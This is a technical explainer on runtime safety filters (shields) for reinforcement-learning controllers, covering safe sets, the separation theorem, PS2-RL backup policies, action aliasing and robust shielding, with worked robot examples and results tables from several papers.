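A runtime safety filter, which some researchers call a *shield*, checks each action the agent proposes before the machine carries it out. It passes safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. As in the two-stage procedure, the agent only has to learn to perform well, but the filter keeps checking actions for as long as the machine runs.

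The filter has to intervene while failure is still avoidable. Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and can speed up or slow down by at most 0.5 m/s². From a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/(2 · 0.5) = v² metres to stop. If it is moving at 1 m/s half a metre from the wall, no action can prevent a crash. The filter must therefore keep the robot in states from which it can avoid failure indefinitely. Control engineers call the set of all such states the *maximal controlled-invariant safe set*. Here, it contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v². An action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in the set.

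If the filter acts ten times a second and the robot is moving at 1 m/s, it allows these accelerations:

| Distance to the wall (m) | Allowed accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 1.21 or more | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1.10 | −0.5 to 0 |
| 1.05 | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| 1.00 | −0.5 only |
| Less than 1.00 | none prevents the crash |

Far from the wall, a filtered agent can do anything the motors permit, whereas with a constant expansion set E, the state that tolerates the smallest correction sets the limit for every state. The filtered agent can adopt a completely different strategy, so E does not limit its performance. However, the filter requires a safety calculation at every step, which the two-stage controller does not need.

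The replacement action can come from a fixed fallback controller, from random sampling among the safe actions, or from *projection*, which picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) points out that these replacement methods often need less computation than action masking, because they need to find only one safe action, not the whole set.

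Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were early to advocate separating verification from training in this way. They verified a family of simple linear controllers designed only for safety, and trained a neural network for performance. The linear controllers take over when the network's next action could move the system out of the verified region. Because the verification never involves the network, the method worked on systems with over 800 dimensions. But it directly supports only linear dynamics with bounded noise. Applying it to a nonlinear system requires a linear approximation, with the approximation error treated as noise.

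### The separation theorem

Many researchers assumed that a filter must hold the agent back. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac prove that a *perfect* filter does not reduce the performance that an agent can ultimately reach. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action, and it never changes an action that is already safe. The theorem treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent trains in a world where every action has a safe result. It makes three claims:

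1. Every training run stays in the safe set, whatever the agent proposes.
2. If a learning algorithm is guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments, it also converges in the filtered one.
3. A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, performs as well as the best safe policy.

The first claim follows from the definition of the filter, provided each run starts in the safe set. The second holds because the filtered environment is an ordinary environment, with fixed rules and bounded rewards.

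To see why the third claim holds, suppose the robot is 1.05 metres from the wall at 1 m/s and can brake fully, brake gently, hold its speed or accelerate. Full braking leads to a total reward of 6 and gentle braking to 8. The other two actions are unsafe, so the filter replaces them with full braking, and the agent gets 6 for proposing either one. The most it can get is therefore 8, which is also the value of the best safe action. The maximum would still be 8 if the filter chose a different safe replacement.

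The proof applies this reasoning to every state at once. If φ(s, a) is the action that the filter outputs in state s when the agent proposes a, the best achievable value V satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. The outputs of a perfect filter are exactly the safe actions, so the maximum over all proposals equals the maximum over safe actions without a filter. Since γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, and the two problems have the same best value. The result also covers imperfect training. If a policy falls short of the best filtered return by some amount, it falls short of the best safe return by no more than that.

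The filter must stay in place after training because an optimal policy in the filtered environment may still output unsafe actions. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and the convergence proofs it builds on mostly cover learners simpler than deep neural networks.

### How realistic is a perfect filter?

If the filter in the example also blocked gentle braking, the agent could get at most 6. The agent would be just as safe, but the third claim would fail. If the filter let the robot accelerate, the first claim would fail. A perfect filter has to match the boundary of the safe set exactly.

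The set of safe actions may even be empty. If wheel slip follows a normal distribution, for instance, it has no maximum size. Each step then has a tiny probability of sending the robot into the wall, so no action is safe in the strict sense of the theorem. The engineer has to assume a limit on the slip, and the guarantee holds only while the slip stays within that limit. The sampled-run check can handle unlimited disturbances because it tolerates a small probability of violation.

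Computing the set is also hard. The standard numerical method divides the state space into a grid, and Oh and colleagues note that it does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has a trillion points.

For their experiments, they therefore trained neural networks to approximate the safe set and a fallback policy. They used two tasks from the benchmark Safety Gymnasium, in which a simulated car must stay inside a walled square. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as possible. Each observation consists of 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task.

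They tried two filters. The value-based filter uses a network's estimate of whether a state is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car slows almost to a standstill without a violation. Because a stationary car stays safe, this check is valid even if the fallback policy is poor.

Across five random seeds per task, the agent with the rollout-based filter had no violations in 100,000 training steps on Goal or 150,000 on Circle. The agent with the value-based filter had some, but fewer than an unfiltered agent trained with the same algorithm (soft actor-critic, or SAC) or an agent trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost. Both filtered agents ended with returns at least as high as the unfiltered agent's. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based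 filter also learned substantially faster than the others and reached a higher return.

The higher return with a filter must come from training, because an unfiltered agent could in principle choose the same actions and earn the same return. On Circle, higher speed brings more reward but also more collisions with the wall, which end the run. The filter keeps fast runs going, so the agent gets more useful data.

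The results support the claim of safe training more directly than the claim of optimality. The rollout-based filter may block actions from which a better fallback policy could have recovered, so it is valid but not necessarily perfect. The safety networks also needed two million training steps, 20 times the number used for the Goal task. The absence of violations refers only to the later training of the task policy. On a real car, the rollout-based filter would need a simulator accurate enough to predict the next 100 steps.

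### PS2-RL: learning the backup first

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids computing the maximal safe set. Its method, PS2-RL, starts from a small region around an equilibrium, such as hovering for a drone, where a simple linear controller provably keeps the system safe. It then adds every state from which a *backup policy* can reach that region within a fixed time without violating the safety constraints. The agent stays safe as long as it remains in this larger set.

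The better the backup policy, the more freedom the agent has. In the wall example, a backup that brakes at only half the robot's full strength needs 2 metres to stop from 1 m/s, so the filter slows the robot down a metre earlier than necessary.

In the first phase, PS2-RL therefore uses reinforcement learning to train the backup policy. A run that safely reaches the certified region after N steps receives a reward of β^N, where β is slightly less than 1, and any other run receives 0. With β = 0.99, the reward is 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.37 after 100. The policy learns to reach the region quickly, which enlarges the set of states from which it arrives in time. Nobody has to verify the learned policy as a whole, because the computer simulates it from the current state during operation. A poor policy shrinks the certified set without making it less safe.

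The second phase freezes the backup policy and trains the task policy. The task policy's final layer projects each proposed action onto the closest action that keeps the backup available. This layer is differentiable, so training can account for its effect.

If both phases find exact solutions, the decomposition theorem of Yun and colleagues guarantees that the resulting policy is safe and is optimal among the policies that the backup policy certifies. Its return matches that of the best safe policy overall only if the certified policies include an optimal safe one. This result is weaker than the separation theorem, but it does not require a perfect filter. The safety guarantee holds for any task policy, even an untrained one, as long as the run starts in the certified set.

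Yun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, a steered vehicle, modelled as a unicycle, follows a winding reference path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, though the safe lane extends only 1.8 metres each way. In the second, a quadrotor with a 10-dimensional state follows a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres, though the ceiling is at 3 metres. They trained each method with 10 seeds and tested every seed in 1,000 runs.

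| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error (m) | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |
| PS2-RL, analytic backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
| Filter with a control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| SAC with a high penalty | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
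| SAC with a low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| SAC with a self-adjusting penalty | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |

Some error is unavoidable because the reference path leaves the lane. A vehicle that followed the path exactly to the edge of the lane, then stayed at the edge until the path returned, would have a sideways error of about 0.35 metres. PS2-RL came fairly close to that with the learned backup, although its speed error was larger than with the analytic backup (0.80 against 0.43 m/s).

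The improvement is consistent with the larger certified sets. On the vehicle task, the learned backup policy raised the measure of recoverable states from 0.23 to 0.33. In a separate study with a longer time allowance, its certified set covered 98.18% of the maximal safe set on the cross-section tested. For the quadrotor, the share of relevant states from which the backup could recover rose from 60% to 84% overall and from 35.5% to 69.3% near the ceiling.

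A filter with a weak backup can reduce performance more than a penalty does. On the quadrotor task, SAC with a high penalty tracked the loop more closely than PS2-RL with the analytic backup, and only about one in a thousand of its runs was unsafe. But the penalty did not guarantee safety, and the engineer could not have known the violation rate before testing.

The guarantee requires a deterministic model of the system in which the inputs enter linearly. A differentiable simulator might also work, but Yun and colleagues leave that for future work. They have not tested the method on hardware. In the experiments, the model inside the filter matched the simulated system, so the 100% safety rates show that the implementation works but not how it would perform with an inaccurate model.

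### Friction between the filter and the learner

A filter can make learning harder even if it leaves the best achievable performance unchanged. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain one reason, which they call *action aliasing*, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When the robot is 1.05 metres from the wall, projection turns proposed accelerations of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 m/s² all into −0.25, so the robot moves the same way and earns the same reward each time. If the best action is −0.4, an agent that proposes 0.5 gets no indication that it should brake harder, because small changes to its proposal have no effect.

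The problem arises wherever the engineer puts the filter. If it is part of the environment, an accurate critic assigns the same value to all these proposals, so its gradient is zero. If it is the last layer of the policy, as in PS2-RL, the gradient disappears in the projection. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable value, but find that aliasing does more harm when the filter is inside the policy. When the filter is in the environment, an inaccurate critic can help because its errors leave a nonzero gradient for the agent to follow.

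The usual remedy is a penalty on the squared distance between the proposed action and the filtered one. In the example, the penalty is 0.56 times its weight for proposing 0.5 but 0.06 times its weight for proposing 0, which draws the agent towards the safe actions. The engineer again has to tune a coefficient in the reward, but a bad choice can harm only performance, since the filter still guarantees safety. The penalty need not lower the best achievable return, because an agent can avoid it by proposing the safe action. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with suitable remedies, a filter inside the policy can match or outperform one in the environment.

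An engineer can design the filter without considering the task, but the agent also has to train with the filter it will use later. When Yun and colleagues trained the quadrotor's task policy without the projection layer and added it afterwards, every run was safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when they trained with the layer. When they removed the layer from a policy trained with it, no run was safe.

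Jin and colleagues point out that when a filter intervenes only at the last moment, the robot can also oscillate at the edge of the safe set, or get stuck where the filter blocks the direct route and the policy proposes no other. Their filter looks several steps ahead. If it predicts a conflict, it simulates the agent and the filter together and updates the agent's estimates of which actions are best. In small grid worlds, looking a few steps ahead was often enough to find the best path.

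### A filter that is active 70% of the time

A high rate of intervention suggests that the filter and the learned policy are in conflict. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) reports a rate of about 70% for a simulated seven-joint robot arm. The agent adds a bounded torque to the base controller's torque, and a filter then adjusts the torque so that a learned Lyapunov function decreases quickly enough. The table compares three of the paper's experiments.

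| Experiment | Steps with intervention | Tracking error (rad) | Base controller's error (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two joints, ideal arm | about 9% | 0.409 | 0.531 |
| Seven joints, new training | 36% | 0.165 | 0.162 |
| Seven joints, resumed training | about 70% | 0.178 to 0.186 | 0.162 |

The intervention rate reached about 70% because training resumed from an earlier agent and Lyapunov function, not because there were more joints. With the same reward, the rate was 36% when training started afresh and 71% when it resumed. The Lyapunov function had adapted to the earlier agent's behaviour, so the filter blocked actions unlike that agent's. Nine variants of the resumed training, most with different rewards, all ended at about 70%. The rise from 9% to 36% might be due to the extra joints, but the two experiments also used different base controllers and friction.

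In the companion paper *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026), Cirrincione and Fagiolini likewise blame the high rate on training the policy and the filter as adversaries. They argue that the rate would fall to zero if training found the best policy that meets the filter's condition. This is true almost by definition, since the filter does not act on a policy that always meets its condition. It does not follow that training will find such a policy.

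On the seven-joint arm, the base controller used an exact model and had the lowest error in the table, so the agent had almost nothing to improve. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much a high intervention rate reduces performance.

A filter can also cause errors of its own. The filter of Cirrincione and Fagiolini changes the proposed torque τ to

τ − ( max(0, b·τ − c) / |b|² ) · b

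where b describes how strongly the torques affect the Lyapunov function, and c is the largest value of b·τ that lets the function fall fast enough. When b is close to zero, the filter needs a huge torque to correct a tiny violation. If b·τ exceeds c by only 0.01 and b has a length of 0.001, the formula changes the torque by 10 newton metres. On a two-joint arm with friction but no load, the average error rose to 22 radians, against 0.5 for the base controller alone. Switching the filter off for small b reduced the instability but did not remove it, so the agent probably contributed too.

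### What each approach requires

The two approaches need different things from the engineer and guarantee different things in return.

| | Two-stage procedure with sampled-run checks | Runtime safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | The ability to run it many times | Usually a model with known limits on its errors |
| Starting point | A base controller that stays safe under disturbances | A safe set or a reliable backup |
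| Calculation during operation | The base controller and one network pass | The agent's calculation and a safety check at every step |
| Specification | Any rule that yields a robustness value for a run | Usually staying out of failure states |
| Guarantee | Most runs of the tested kind, with a stated confidence | Every run, if the assumptions hold |
| Safety during training | Not covered | Covered once the filter exists |

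The model is often the deciding factor, because a filter has to predict what an action will do.

An engineer can sometimes learn that prediction from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled transitions to estimate a range for each transition probability, so that all the true probabilities lie within their ranges with a chosen confidence. The filter starts with a risk budget, such as a 5% chance of violating the specification, and allows an action only if its expected risk stays within the remaining budget even for the worst probabilities in the ranges. Suppose an action may lead to a state with an unavoidable 40% violation risk and is otherwise harmless. The filter allows the action if the chance of reaching that state is at most 10%, because the risk is then at most 4%, but blocks it if the chance could be 20%,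 because the risk could then be 8%.

The guarantee, like that of the sampled-run check, has a violation probability and a confidence level, but it also covers training once the filter is in place. The filter permits exactly those policies that are safe for every model within the estimated ranges. However, the method needs a finite number of states, or at least a finite description of what matters for safety. The evasion robot example has seven variables: two position coordinates and a heading for both the robot and the obstacle, plus the obstacle's speed. Dividing each variable into 20 intervals gives 1.28 billion states, and the engineer would need data on every action in each state.

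The filter of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also handles temporal rules, because it tracks which part of the rule the system has already fulfilled. For the evasion rule, it would have to track whether the robot is still turning or may already drive straight. It would then block any action after which the robot could no longer complete the manoeuvre as prescribed. The sampled-run check evaluates the rule on finished runs, so it does not need to track this progress during operation.

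On a graphics processor, PS2-RL took 0.34 milliseconds per decision for the vehicle and 0.62 for the quadrotor. Adding two walls to the quadrotor's ceiling raised the number of constraints from 110 to 312 but the time only to 0.82 milliseconds. These times are short enough for most robots, although a small machine may not carry such a processor. Training the quadrotor's backup policy took 40 minutes, and training its task policy took almost 13 hours.

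Moving obstacles make it difficult to prove safety in advance, because the proof has to cover every possible situation. Jin and colleagues note that in such environments, methods that verify a whole policy beforehand, such as scenario optimisation, often cannot efficiently give more than probabilistic guarantees. A filter has to cover only the present situation and what could follow from it, so it can give a hard guarantee with less effort. The filter still needs a limit on how the obstacles can move, and if that limit is very loose, the robot may have to keep so far away from them that it makes little progress.

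An engineer can also combine the two approaches. The sampled-run check treats the agent and its filter as a single controller, so it can certify a filter that has no safety proof, such as the value-based one in Safety Gymnasium.
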